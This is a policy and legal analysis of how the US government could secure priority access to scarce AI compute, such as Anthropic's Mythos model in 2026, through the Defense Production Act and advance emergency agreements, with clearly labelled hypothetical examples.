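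*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) proposes open-weight models, which anyone can download. No supplier can withdraw such a model from a government that has a copy. This answers Michael's fear of a refusal in the middle of a fight, but an agency still needs machines to run the model. In April, there was also no open model that could replace Mythos, which is why Anthropic could speak of a head start for defenders.

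### Could a claimed shortage hide other motives?

A government that wants to keep a model from someone can cite a shortage of compute, and outsiders can't check this claim while the developer's figures are secret. Several observers suspected other motives in the Mythos dispute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the European Union was pressing Anthropic to give important European companies access. He asks whether the White House was worried about security, angry with the Europeans, or hoping to hack them. An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign computers can lose access when their owners fix the flaws it uses, though no reporting shows that this influenced the decision. In June, after the export order, Combs (2026) raised the possibility of punishment in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*

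Although there was certainly hostility toward Anthropic, the White House's opposition does not seem to have been meant as punishment. Axios reports that on 30 April, the day after news of the opposition, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. But that week the White House was trying to bring the company back into government, and in June it accepted a larger expansion and asked OpenAI to delay a model too.

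The suspicion that compute was a secondary reason is better founded. Officials objected to 70 users of the most dangerous model and ignored the far larger growth elsewhere in Anthropic's business, as people worried mainly about security would. They may also have sincerely believed there was a shortage. An official facing a real shortage can make the claim more credible by giving the number of requests that failed or ran late, asking for a limit on usage rather than on the number of customers, and naming the date or the new capacity that would end the shortage. No published account says officials did any of this in April.

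### Which companies gain

Even a priority rule made in good faith gives some companies a financial advantage over others. Freezing access at about 50 organisations protected the lead of those that already had Mythos, including JPMorganChase. Smaller banks without access had to wait while their largest competitor repaired its software.

Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz cites, thought the refusal itself did little harm but set a worrying precedent. He argues that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders and companies with connections. Mowshowitz adds that such decisions make planning impossible and invite corruption. He thinks a formal review of the most powerful new models could be right if its rules were clear. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was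 deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The government can also favour or punish developers. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against its policies, unless an agency head grants an exception of up to a year. Michael Horowitz, a former Department of Defense official, asks how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that when the government regulates by contract, the agency negotiating the contract gains "a huge amount of power" over policy.

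Priority access requires someone to decide who counts as a national-security user. If the label covers contractors, a defence company could get its ordinary office work done ahead of a competitor's. Giving priority to particular tasks rather than to users, and limiting how much computing each agency may use this way, would make such favours less likely.

### Would companies build less?

Suppose a developer can buy a rack that costs $10 million over its life and brings in $11 million from selling computing time. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the government forbids those sales and the developer finds no other use for the rack, the expected income falls to $9.9 million and the developer should not buy it. A rule meant to manage a shortage would then make the next one worse by discouraging developers from adding capacity. Reserving capacity has the opposite effect, because an agency's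 commitment to pay for years gives the developer a reason to build.

Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, identified the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its sale of shares. But this power had little visible effect on building in 2026. Anthropic kept signing large deals for compute during and after the restrictions, and demand was so strong that a developer could expect to sell any machine the government left it. The risk would matter more in a weaker market, when lenders examine each contract more closely.

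### Allies and safety researchers

A rule that serves the US government first does not determine where its allies rank. In late April, governments could not agree on who should be able to use Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access with the June expansion (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the Financial Times). Ten days later, the export order made Anthropic's newer models unavailable to every foreigner. The United States has selfish reasons to rank allies above ordinary customers, since it shares intelligence and military networks with them and a flaw in software they both use endangers both sides. The American public doesn't pay for NATO's subscription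 or a European bank's, so cost is no reason to refuse them.

Safety research is easy to overlook because no customers complain when it loses compute. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If research took as much as 73 percent of all compute, safety had about 4 percent of the total, roughly equal to the generous estimate of the military's wartime use. If Anthropic took machines from safety research to serve an agency with that much demand, it could displace all of that research.

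Gan's results suggest that this would be a bad time to serve national-security users first. In his model, safety research is worth most early on, because its findings lower every later risk. For the same loss to customers, giving safety research a constant share of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent, while concentrating the research at the start lowers it to 51 percent. Gan points out that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September sets aside no compute for safety research. A rule with only two classes of user would put outside researchers in an even weaker position, since a university group testing a model for dangerous behaviour would have to wait behind an agency's routine work, such as preparing slides.

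## Can the US government order a company to serve it first?

The US government can very probably order a company to serve it first for national-defence work. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put a defence order ahead of a company's other work, and its wording is broad enough to include AI services. The Act gives weaker support to a demand that a company change its product or turn other customers away. When officials opposed wider access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, they asked Anthropic to hold off, and they are not known to have used this law or any other.

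### The power to reorder and the power to allocate

Congress passed the Act less than three months after the Korean War began. It modelled the Act on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The original law also let the government requisition property and control wages and prices. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, so officials can no longer use the Act to seize a data centre.

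Section 101, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the President two powers. First, he may require a company to perform a contract or order ahead of any other if he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He may also require a company to accept such an order if he finds the company capable of doing the work. Second, he may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way he thinks the national defence needs.

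The two powers affect other customers very differently. If an agency uses the first to get its Mythos jobs done, the bank analyst's request waits longer, but the bank remains a customer and gets whatever capacity is left. The second would let the government tell Anthropic how to divide its machines among different uses, even before any agency had placed an order.

The President has delegated both powers to several departments. Agriculture handles food, for example, while Health and Human Services handles medical supplies. The Commerce Department handles all materials, services and facilities not assigned to another department, according to a regulation reproduced by Lexaris. Computing therefore falls to Commerce, which runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules for how agencies use the Act.

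Under those rules, allocation is a last resort. According to *Allocation Actions* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, Commerce may allocate only if putting individual orders first would not meet defence needs, or would severely disrupt normal supply for a long time. It must first write a plan stating what it will allocate, how much goes to each purpose, when the measure starts and ends, and how it will affect civilians. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and it may not ration goods or services at retail. The retail limit might protect monthly Claude subscribers, though it was almost certainly not written with them in mind.

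An allocation order can take three forms. A set-aside would make Anthropic keep some Mythos capacity free for future defence orders. With a directive, Commerce could make the company move machines from research to inference, or stop using them for a particular purpose. An allotment limits how much capacity may go to a specific defence use.

The government must meet further conditions before it can control the civilian market. The Commerce Secretary must find in writing that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting normal distribution badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The President must then approve the finding.

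The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all. But the statute, as reprinted in Justia's *Section 2071*, applies the condition only when the government wants to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An agency that only wants its own order filled first does not need the President to find that anything is scarce. The volume of routine use also supports this reading, since agencies applied more than 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about 1,000 a day.

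In 1991 Congress added "services" to the allocation power but not to the clause about the civilian market, which refers only to "material". A government lawyer could argue that model access is a service, so the government can control it without a finding. President Trump's March 2020 order on medical supplies supports the opposite reading. It included a finding that those supplies met the conditions, and it gave the health secretary control over "materials (including applicable services)" in the civilian market. An administration that wanted to withstand a lawsuit would probably make the finding.

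The government rarely uses its allocation power. In the best-known recent case, in April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and medical gloves from leaving the country. The measure restricted which customers a company could serve, but it covered physical goods that hospitals were visibly running out of during a declared emergency.

### The law expires on 11 December 2026

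As of 5 December 2026, Title I is in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it. It had been due to end on 30 September, until a clause in the stopgap funding law, published on GovInfo, moved the date. The House passed that law by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and it took effect when the President signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

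The Act has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense: from October 1990 to August 1991, and in October and November 2025. After the first lapse, Congress renewed the law retroactively. A company that receives an order during a lapse therefore can't be sure the order will stay unenforceable.

Some parts of the Act have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes. These include section 707, which protects companies from lawsuits over what they did to comply. The President could also fall back on the Selective Service Act of 1948 to place compulsory orders for the armed forces. But that law covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits a server much better than an answer from a model.

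A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The President could then use the priority power only to deal with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Senate had no matching bill in mid-August. The limit might matter less than it seems, because a President can declare a national emergency himself, and one over foreign cyberattacks has existed since 2015. Still, an agency that wanted faster answers from a model for routine work would have to connect its order to such an emergency.

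### A rated order for Mythos, step by step

The following case is invented. The NSA wants Mythos to produce a billion output tokens a day for 30 days, to search military software for flaws. Anthropic's machines for running Mythos can produce 10 billion tokens a day, and other customers already use 9.5 billion.

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, to which Commerce has delegated the right to place rated orders. A civilian agency without such a delegation would have to ask Commerce first. A rated order also requires a written determination that the programme promotes the national defence. The Secretary of Defense makes this determination for military production, and the Secretary of Homeland Security makes it for most programmes outside the military and energy. Commerce's delegation excludes items used mainly for administration, such as personnel management, so the department could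 not properly rate an order for a model used mainly to format slides.

A rated order needs a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a notice that begins "This is a rated order certified for national defense use", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). The rating combines the letters DO or DX, which give the priority, with a symbol that identifies the programme. The Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) gives DX-A2 as a common example, where A2 stands for missiles. The list of symbols has entries for aircraft, ships and electronic equipment but none for AI, so the NSA would probably use A7, for electronic and communications equipment, or a miscellaneous category.

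DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. The department's leadership reserves the DX rating for a short list of its most important programmes. The NSA's order would almost certainly be rated DO.

An order for compute needs a more carefully specified delivery date than an order for radios. Under the rules, the date can't be "as soon as possible". If the NSA asks for a billion tokens by midnight each day, Anthropic may run the jobs at three in the morning. An agency that needs quick answers has to specify a response time in the order, for instance by requiring that 95 percent of requests start within ten seconds. Whether a response time counts as a delivery date is untested, but nothing obvious rules it out.

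Under the 2003 Code of Federal Regulations, a company such as Anthropic "shall accept every rated order received" and fill it regardless of other orders it has taken, with a few exceptions. Under the version Commerce issued in 2014, the company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. In an emergency, an agency can set a much shorter limit, as short as six hours if a disaster or attack has already happened.

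If Anthropic cannot deliver on time, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage. It may not reject an order on the grounds that its machines are busy with unrated customers. It must also refuse a DO order that would interfere with a rated order it has already accepted.

A company may refuse a priority order when the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or when it does not supply the item. It may also refuse to supply things it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This exception could matter for AI because developers often run new models internally for some time before selling access to them. It would not cover Mythos, which has had paying users since the spring, but it might cover an unreleased successor. The Commerce Department can override any of these grounds for refusal.

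Total demand is now 10.5 billion tokens a day, half a billion more than Anthropic's machines can produce. Anthropic could cut its other customers by about 5 percent, or it could avoid cutting them by taking machines from its own research. The NSA has the same rights either way. If the other customers used only 8.5 billion tokens a day, Anthropic would not have to cut anyone's service, because the rules require a company to rearrange its schedule only when it would otherwise miss a rated order's delivery date.

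Ratings are also less useful when many agencies have them. If two DO orders conflict, Anthropic must first fill the one due earlier, or the one it received earlier if both are due on the same date. An agency with a warning about an attack would have no advantage over one with a rated order for an ordinary software scan, unless it could get a DX rating.

Anthropic may not charge the NSA more than it charges for comparable orders. At the list price of $125 per million output tokens, the order would cost $125,000 a day, or $3.75 million in all. The Act does not supply the money, so it would not have helped the Army when its token pool ran out in June. It is less clear whether a company that sells faster service at a premium may charge that premium to a customer who has priority by law. The company would argue that the comparable order is one for its premium tier. An agency could answer that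 its priority comes from the rating, so it should pay the standard rate.

If Anthropic cannot produce the half billion tokens on its own fleet and needs more machines from Amazon, it must pass the rating on by placing a rated order with Amazon, which then has to put that order ahead of unrated customers. Amazon would do the same with its own suppliers. This is one of the Act's strengths, since a developer that rents its machines can't promise much on its own. The requirement is weaker abroad, because US law cannot compel a factory in Taiwan to make chips for one customer first.

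The rating covers what Anthropic needs to fill this order, but it does not entitle the company to priority for a new data centre. A supplier that needs something agencies do not normally rate can ask for permission to use a rating, under eCFR's *Requests for priority rating authority*. Commerce staff also help when orders get stuck, though eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance* says the department's involvement is generally unnecessary once it has authorised a rating. Most of the 2.5 million ratings probably passed from buyer to supplier without anyone in Washington looking at them.

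A bank that loses some of its contracted service because of a government order may want to sue Anthropic. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a company from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It covers only the cuts the order made necessary. If Anthropic cut the bank's service by 20 percent when 5 would have been enough, the bank could still claim damages for the difference. The section also doesn't compensate Anthropic for the business it loses if the bank moves to a competitor.

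A company that wilfully disobeys an order to serve the government first risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a company of Anthropic's size. The prison term, a court order to comply and the loss of government business would matter more.

If a rated order included a response time, it could protect an agency on shared commercial machines about as well as the absolute priority in the earlier queueing example. It could not create capacity on a classified network. For that shortage, the Act is more useful for buying hardware. The Department of Defense could rate an order for Grace Blackwell systems, and Nvidia or its American distributors would have to deliver them before commercial orders. This is close to the law's original purpose, though it would not supply the secure buildings. Title III, a different part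 of the Act, can help pay for power and other supply.

### Does model access count as a service?

Much of the above assumes that the Act covers inference, which no court appears to have decided. The argument that it does starts with the text. Section 101 mentions services, and section 702 defines them as "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" a range of activities, including the use of an industrial resource or critical technology and "other national defense programs and activities". Running a model to find flaws in military software easily fits that last category. The Commerce rules also include technical information, processes and services among the items an agency can order.

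Congress has also repeatedly widened the law, expanding the meaning of "national defense" from military production to disasters, terrorism and other emergencies, according to Neenan and Nicastro. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to require AI developers to report on their largest training runs. He relied on Title VII, which lets the government collect information about industry, so his order is not a precedent for making a company serve one customer before others. But it shows that his administration regarded frontier AI as part of the industrial base to which the Act applies. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

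A company resisting an order would point out that the definition lists construction, transport and the production of goods before a general phrase. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those before it. The system of delivery dates and product categories was also built around factories, and the rules exclude some communications services, which have a separate priority scheme. A cloud company might say that its business resembles those services more than a missile plant.

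The first objection is stronger, but it probably fails. Transport is on the list, and it is also a service with shared capacity, in which one customer's cargo displaces another's. It would also be odd if the government could order the server that runs a model but not computing time on that server. The communications exclusion concerns the lines that carry data between an agency and a data centre, so it has little bearing on the chips inside the data centre.

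It is less clear that the government can order a company to serve it first when an agency wants something other than processing. A copy of the model's weights for a classified network might count as technical information, or as a product that Anthropic does not normally sell. Anthropic has supplied models for such networks, which weakens the second argument. But a developer that had never let its weights leave its own machines could argue that it does not supply what the agency ordered.

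### The threat of February 2026

The Department of Defense raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic two months before the dispute over Mythos, while the two disagreed over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until that Friday to lift the limits. If he did not, the department might cancel its business with the company, designate it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Act to force it to comply.

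Amodei refused. He pointed out that two of the threats contradicted each other, because the department would be calling Anthropic a danger to its supply chain while also calling Claude essential to national security. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and did not invoke the Act, so no court tested whether he could have invoked it.

The department wanted the same service from Anthropic on different conditions. Anthropic was not refusing to sell, and nobody complained that other customers were being served first. The Act gives much less help with a dispute over conditions than with a refusal or a delay. Under Section 707, a supplier may not impose different terms on rated orders than on "generally comparable orders". This protects the government from worse treatment than other customers get, but does not obviously entitle it to better treatment. The exception for buyers who will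 not meet regular terms of sale also favours the company, provided its restrictions are regular terms.

The government would have answered that section 101 lets the President require a company to accept any contract he considers necessary, including its terms. On this reading, the company would have to honor a term permitting the use of Claude for all lawful purposes, just like any other term. Commerce wrote the rules, so it could also direct the company not to rely on the exception in them.

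The strength of that argument depends on what Anthropic would have to do to comply. If it only had to delete a sentence from a contract, it would run the same model on the same machines, and the government could say that it was ordering an existing product. If Claude itself declined certain requests, Anthropic would have to change its safeguards or train a different version. A supplier may refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and a Claude without its refusals is arguably such an item. An order to create one would look more like an order to design a new weapon than a demand for priority, and the text of section 101 is about performing orders first.

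The government could respond that defence contractors build things to military specifications all the time, and that Anthropic had already adapted models for classified work. The statute covers companies "capable" of performing an order, and Anthropic knows how to train a model. But contractors normally agree to such work. Forcing a company to develop a product it objects to would stretch a law about priorities a long way, and a judge would probably want clearer language from Congress.

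In May, officials were finalising an NSA contract without the disputed wording. This suggests that the government did not need to win this argument, because the agency could get the capability it wanted on terms that Anthropic accepted.

### What could officials have ordered in April?

A rated order was the natural solution if the worry was that 70 more organisations would slow the government down. The department would not have needed to make a finding about the civilian market, and Anthropic could still have admitted the new organisations as long as it delivered the government's work on time. If the department had placed a DO order on 29 April, the day the White House's opposition became public, Anthropic would have had to answer by 20 May, 13 days before access widened on 2 June.

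None of the press accounts of the dispute mentions such an order. One reason may be that the department would have had to compel service from a company it had just blacklisted, a contradiction Amodei had pointed out in February. A civilian agency could have asked for a rating without that embarrassment, but most civilian departments did not yet have access to the model. A friendly request was also faster, as officials may have expected.

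A rated order could not have kept the 70 organisations out. The government would have needed an allocation, probably a directive forbidding Anthropic to use its machines for new Mythos customers. Commerce would have had to explain why priority for the government's own orders was not enough, which would have been difficult with no reported rated order to cite. Its plan would have had to include the quantities involved, the effect on civilians and an end date. It would also have had to treat suppliers fairly, which is awkward when only one company makes the model. Mythos was not on general sale, so lawyers could have argued over whether the directive controlled "general distribution". The government seems unlikely to have managed all this within a few weeks, and even less likely to have won a case about a shortage that Anthropic denied.

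The security objection had no better basis in Title I, which is about supplying the national defence and contains no general power to license dangerous products. No other US law required Anthropic to get approval before giving a model to an American hospital. The Commerce Department used export law in June, but that law covers access by foreigners. In April it could have stopped a foreign utility from joining or a US company's foreign staff from using the model, but not the company's American employees.

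In April, the officials were relying on persuasion. Anthropic could legally refuse, but refusing carried risks. The company was fighting the government in court over the blacklist while negotiating for the NSA's business, and Hegseth had already shown what he might do to a company that refused him. A request under those conditions can work much like an order, but without the written findings, end date or right to challenge it that would come with an order.

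Courts have treated informal government pressure on companies in different ways. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued a manufacturer that had delivered about ninety aircraft late during the Vietnam War. Officials had pressed the manufacturer to put military work first, often without a formal order, and the appeals court held that this pressure could excuse the delays. In *Hus Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), a meat company argued that it had kept its plants open during the pandemic at the federal government's direction. Another appeals court found that officials had encouraged the company but not directed it, and sent the case back to state court. The two cases concerned different legal questions, but a company that gives way to informal pressure takes more risk than one that has a rated order.

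Anthropic's risk in April was small, because the 70 organisations were waiting for an offer and probably had no contract to enforce. If officials had asked the company to cut service to existing customers, the risk would have been much larger, and Anthropic would have had good reason to ask for the order in writing.

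## Can priority be agreed before an emergency?

Since the 1950s, U.S. airlines have promised aircraft to the military in advance, and telephone companies repair the most important lines first under a federal scheme. A similar agreement for AI computing is possible. The White House called for one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but none has become public.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), collected in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, recommends that the Department of Defense prepare for a major conflict by making agreements with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". Developers such as Anthropic are covered only as "other relevant private sector entities", although priority for Claude Mythos would often need Anthropic's signature as well as the cloud company's.

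The department has since signed several AI contracts, none of which is known to contain such a promise. In April 2026 Google amended its contract to allow classified work and to let the department's software send requests to Google's models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Another Google contract, worth up to $200 million, offers the department all of the company's AI infrastructure in the continental United States, according to Google Cloud. But access to that infrastructure does not determine whose work runs first when it is at capacity. When the department announced its agreements with eight companies in May, it said they would "prevent AI vendor lock", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Avoiding dependence on one vendor is a different aim from securing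 priority, though a second supplier does help in a shortage.

Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, told Congress that month that the department was working with industry to use computing capacity "that is already available today" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Those talks may have covered emergencies. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that outsiders could not verify progress on 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations by late August, and the report does not discuss priority access. An unpublished agreement may therefore exist. If it were kept secret, a hospital or bank that buys from the same provider could not plan for losing service.

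### How airlines lend their aircraft

Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines commit particular aircraft for military use in an emergency. The programme grew out of the Berlin airlift of 1948 and 1949, when the military ran short of transport aircraft. With the Defense Secretary's approval, the head of US Transportation Command can call up the aircraft in three stages, meant for a regional crisis, a major war and a national mobilisation. The airlines then have 24 to 48 hours to make the aircraft available, and their own crews fly them. The stage determines how many aircraft the military gets, and each airline decides which commercial flights to cancel.

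The government pays for every mission at rates set beforehand, but the main incentive for members is a share of the military's routine passenger and cargo business in peacetime. Members that commit more aircraft can get more of that business.

By the end of 2021 the military had activated the fleet three times: for the Gulf War of 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. In the Gulf War the fleet carried more than 60 percent of the passengers and about a quarter of the cargo that went by air. In 2021 the military called up only 18 aircraft, which took evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan. The military has never used the fleet's third stage. After the Gulf War, airlines complained that competitors had taken their customers while their aircraft were away, and the government reserved more of its peacetime business for airlines in the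 fleet.

An AI company would have the same worry, and the government has less to offer it. The Department of Defense's main cloud contract is capped at $9 billion over several years, shared among four suppliers, while Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. A developer that already has more customers than it can serve will not give up machines to win routine government business. It would probably want a fee for standing ready.

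Aircraft are also more interchangeable. Almost any large airliner can carry soldiers, but an agency that needs Mythos cannot use a rack unless Anthropic has put the model on it. But a rack can change users within minutes if the weights are stored nearby, while an airliner may first have to cross an ocean.

### How telephone companies rank their repairs

The Federal Communications Commission created Telecommunications Service Priority in 1988. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs the programme and gives each eligible line one of five priority levels. Lines for national leadership and attack warning can rank highest, and hospitals and emergency call centres typically get level three. A private organisation needs a federal sponsor, and users have to confirm periodically that they still need the priority.

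Nobody has to declare an emergency for the scheme to apply. When lines fail, the carrier first repairs those with a priority level, in order of priority, and then the rest. An organisation that urgently needs a new line can also ask for priority installation, and if the carrier has no spare equipment, it may disconnect a less important customer. The user usually pays the carrier a set-up charge and a small monthly fee. Carriers used the scheme after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

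A computing agreement could likewise rank work by its function instead of by the institution doing it, so that a water utility's urgent repair would come before an agency's office work.

Other parts of the telephone priority scheme are harder to copy for AI computing. A telephone line either works or it doesn't, so both sides know when the carrier has done its job. An AI service can respond late or substitute a weaker model, so the agreement has to define how much delay or substitution counts as a failure. Priority repair also only restores the service a customer had before, while an agency in a crisis may need many times its usual computing.

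### The pandemic computing pool

In March 2020 the US government, universities and technology companies pooled supercomputers for coronavirus research. The pool was working within a week and later had 43 members. By October 2021 it had reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021).

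The members moved quickly, without formal partnership agreements, so the pool could support only open, publishable research, which ruled out most security work. Other scientists had also been using the machines, and their projects had to wait. The council concluded that the government should negotiate agreements before the next emergency, and it proposed a standing reserve modelled partly on the air fleet. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, later set up a pilot office for the reserve. *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (Cohen and Patel, 2025) describes an exercise in which experts practised allocating federal computers in two imaginary disasters. These efforts mostly concerned scientific research, but displacing other users' work would be just as much of a problem with AI models.

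### What a computing agreement has to settle

The agreement should first define what triggers it. For a surge in demand, a named official should have to decide, as with the air fleet, and give a reason the company can check, such as the number of urgent requests that failed. Recovery from an outage can follow a fixed ranking without any decision. If ordinary busy periods could trigger the agreement, the agency would have permanent priority while paying only for occasional priority.

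The amount of compute is harder to agree in advance, because figures from the Iran war differ so much. Stanley reported four times as many users and an eightfold rise in daily "AI data consumption". The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank on technology and security, says daily token volume rose by 4,425 percent to a peak of 20 billion, which implies a 45-fold increase from about 440 million. The two sources may be counting different things, but an agreement sized for an eightfold rise would have fallen far short of a 45-fold one.

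For a war on the scale of the Iran war, the department could reserve enough computing to cover the peak for about $144 million a year. Reserving enough for a war that needed a hundred times as much would cost about $14 billion a year, and nearly all of those machines would sit idle in peacetime. The think tank expects a war with China to need far more computing than the department now plans for. An agreement to lend machines makes the most financial sense for a war like that.

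OpenAI wants the government to have dedicated machines instead. In a letter to congressional leaders, the company's head of global affairs compared them to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI would benefit if the government had more machines that can run its models. The comparison is weak in one respect, because computing time, unlike oil, can't be stored for later use.

An agreement should state how much notice the company gets for each type of work, since batch jobs are quicker to pause than a training run. It needs an end date, after which a more senior official has to renew it. It also needs a list of whose work stops first. Without one, the company will probably spare its largest customers, so a small hospital would lose service before a bank.

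An agency that uses its priority has to pay for the machines and compensate the customers who lose access to them. Holding the right to priority costs the agency nothing when there is no emergency, so charging for its use is also the best protection against overuse.

The agency and the provider both have to rehearse. An agency that has never sent its data to the provider's machines will spend the first days of a crisis setting up accounts, permissions and network links. A useful test would be to move real work onto a few racks for several hours, without warning the engineers, and measure how long the move took.

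The agency should also have to return machines as its need falls. Officials in a crisis have good reason to keep spare racks in case they need them later, and the people waiting for those racks have no say. The agreement could require the agency to release any rack that has run below half capacity for a day, unless the official in charge objects in writing.

### An invented agreement over two weeks

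Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 racks. An agency normally uses 20 of them. Hospitals and utilities with protected status use 130, ordinary customers 500, batch jobs 120 and the company's research 180. The other 50 stay free for sudden peaks in demand.

Under the agreement, the agency can call up 240 more racks for 14 days. It gets 60 within hours, 160 after one day and all 240 after three. Batch jobs stop first. Researchers then give up at most half their racks, and ordinary customers supply the rest. The company keeps the 50 free racks free and takes none from the hospitals and utilities.

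| Days | Extra racks for the agency | Taken from batch jobs | From research | From ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 160 | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| 4–9 | 240 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 10–12 | 130 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 13–14 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

On day 9 the records show that the agency is using little more than half of its extra racks, so 110 of them go back the next morning. Ordinary customers lose 6 percent of their capacity for six days and get it all back on day 10.

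Over the two weeks, the agency uses 2,310 extra rack-days. At $20,000 each, slightly more than the late-November rental price of Nvidia's B300 chips, these cost $46.2 million. The agency also pays a 50 percent premium, totaling $16.6 million, on the 1,660 rack-days taken from batch and ordinary customers, and the company passes the premium on to those customers as credit. Separately, the agency pays $35 million a year for the right to call on the racks, which is 2 percent of what reserving them all year would cost.

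The total for the year is about $98 million, compared with $1.75 billion for reserving 240 racks all year. Even if the agency paid the higher rate on every rack, reserving would be cheaper only if it needed all 240 for more than about 240 days a year. A company that expected a long war would ask for more than the 2 percent fee, but even at ten times that fee, the agreement would cost less than a quarter as much as reserving.

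The batch customers bear most of the burden, losing 1,480 rack-days. If the company can find 60 spare rack-days a day on nights and weekends, it needs another 25 days to catch up, so a two-week emergency delays some of their work for more than five weeks. The credit of $10,000 per rack-day may be fair for a bank that was summarising old documents, but not for a software developer whose security scan came a month too late. The company could let such customers pay in advance for a better place in the order.

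If the agency turned out to need 400 racks more than the agreement provided, the government could place a compulsory rated order for them, but much less would be known about who would lose service.

### Could existing contracts hold these terms?

The department's current cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, dates from December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle share it, as Fortune (2022) reported, and compete for individual orders. The contract has a $9 billion ceiling but doesn't guarantee the suppliers that much business. Forrester analyst Devin Dickerson thought at the time that having four suppliers could strengthen the department's bargaining position. That applies to price in normal times, but in a worldwide rush for AI chips, all four suppliers may run out of spare capacity at once.

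The next cloud contract is a better opportunity to agree priority. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which buys the department's cloud services, wants to include companies beyond the big four (Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*). The department could require companies to commit machines for emergencies in order to join, or give more orders to those that commit more, as it does with airlines. It has the most leverage before it awards the contract, because afterwards it would have to pay each supplier separately for a new promise.

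Terms with cloud companies would not cover developers who rent machines from them. The contract that the National Security Agency and Anthropic were reported to be finalising in May covers the developer's side, but officials mentioned no guaranteed capacity. Without that guarantee, the agency could have the right to use Mythos and still wait behind many other customers. The White House wanted other companies to sign similar contracts, so the gap would matter beyond one agency.

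The agency's classified work runs mainly on Amazon's isolated networks, so a capacity promise from Anthropic would do little there unless Amazon made a matching one. Anthropic could make the promise alone for work on its commercial service, but it would have to be able to keep it with rented machines. The simplest arrangement would be a single agreement between the agency, Anthropic and Amazon, with Anthropic responsible for the model and Amazon for the hardware.

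### Would slower service break the June memorandum's rule?

In the national-security memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "disable or degrade" an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can prevent the use of such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials feared deliberate interference, but in a shortage a company can slow a system down without meaning harm.

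The memorandum gives orders to agencies, so a company cannot breach it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the principles to become contract requirements, and whether a company had breached those would depend on their wording. The memorandum does not define "degrade", but its definition of incident response refers to "intentional or unintentional performance degradation", which suggests that degradation need not be deliberate. The same section requires agencies to protect the availability of AI systems. An agency lawyer could therefore argue that a company has degraded a military system if it slows the system by signing up too many customers.

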